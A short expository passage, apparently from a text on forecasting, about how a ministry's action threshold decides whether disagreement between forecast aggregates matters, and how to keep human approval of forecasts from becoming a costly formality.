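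Whether a dispute matters also depends on the threshold. The five ceasefire forecasts have a mean of 30%, a median of 20% and an extremized aggregate of 15%. With a threshold of 10%, the ministry would prepare the convoy whichever figure it used, so a review would change the decision only if it found that the true chance was much lower. If being unprepared were only four times as bad as preparing needlessly, the threshold would be 25%. Only the mean would then favour preparing, and a morning of an analyst's time could settle the decision.

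Human approval can become a formality. An analyst who signs 40 forecasts a day without time to check them takes the blame for errors but prevents few of them. An official can instead take responsibility for how the ministry uses the forecasts, the threshold at which it acts and the rules on when staff may change a number. If the ministry still wants a person to approve individual forecasts, it should store the original aggregate next to the approved one so that it can compare their accuracy. Suppose the approved forecasts are worse by 0.01 on average. At the ministry's valuation, each approval then costs €100 in lost accuracy on top of €150 for the analyst's time, and the ministry can decide whether accountability is worth that price.
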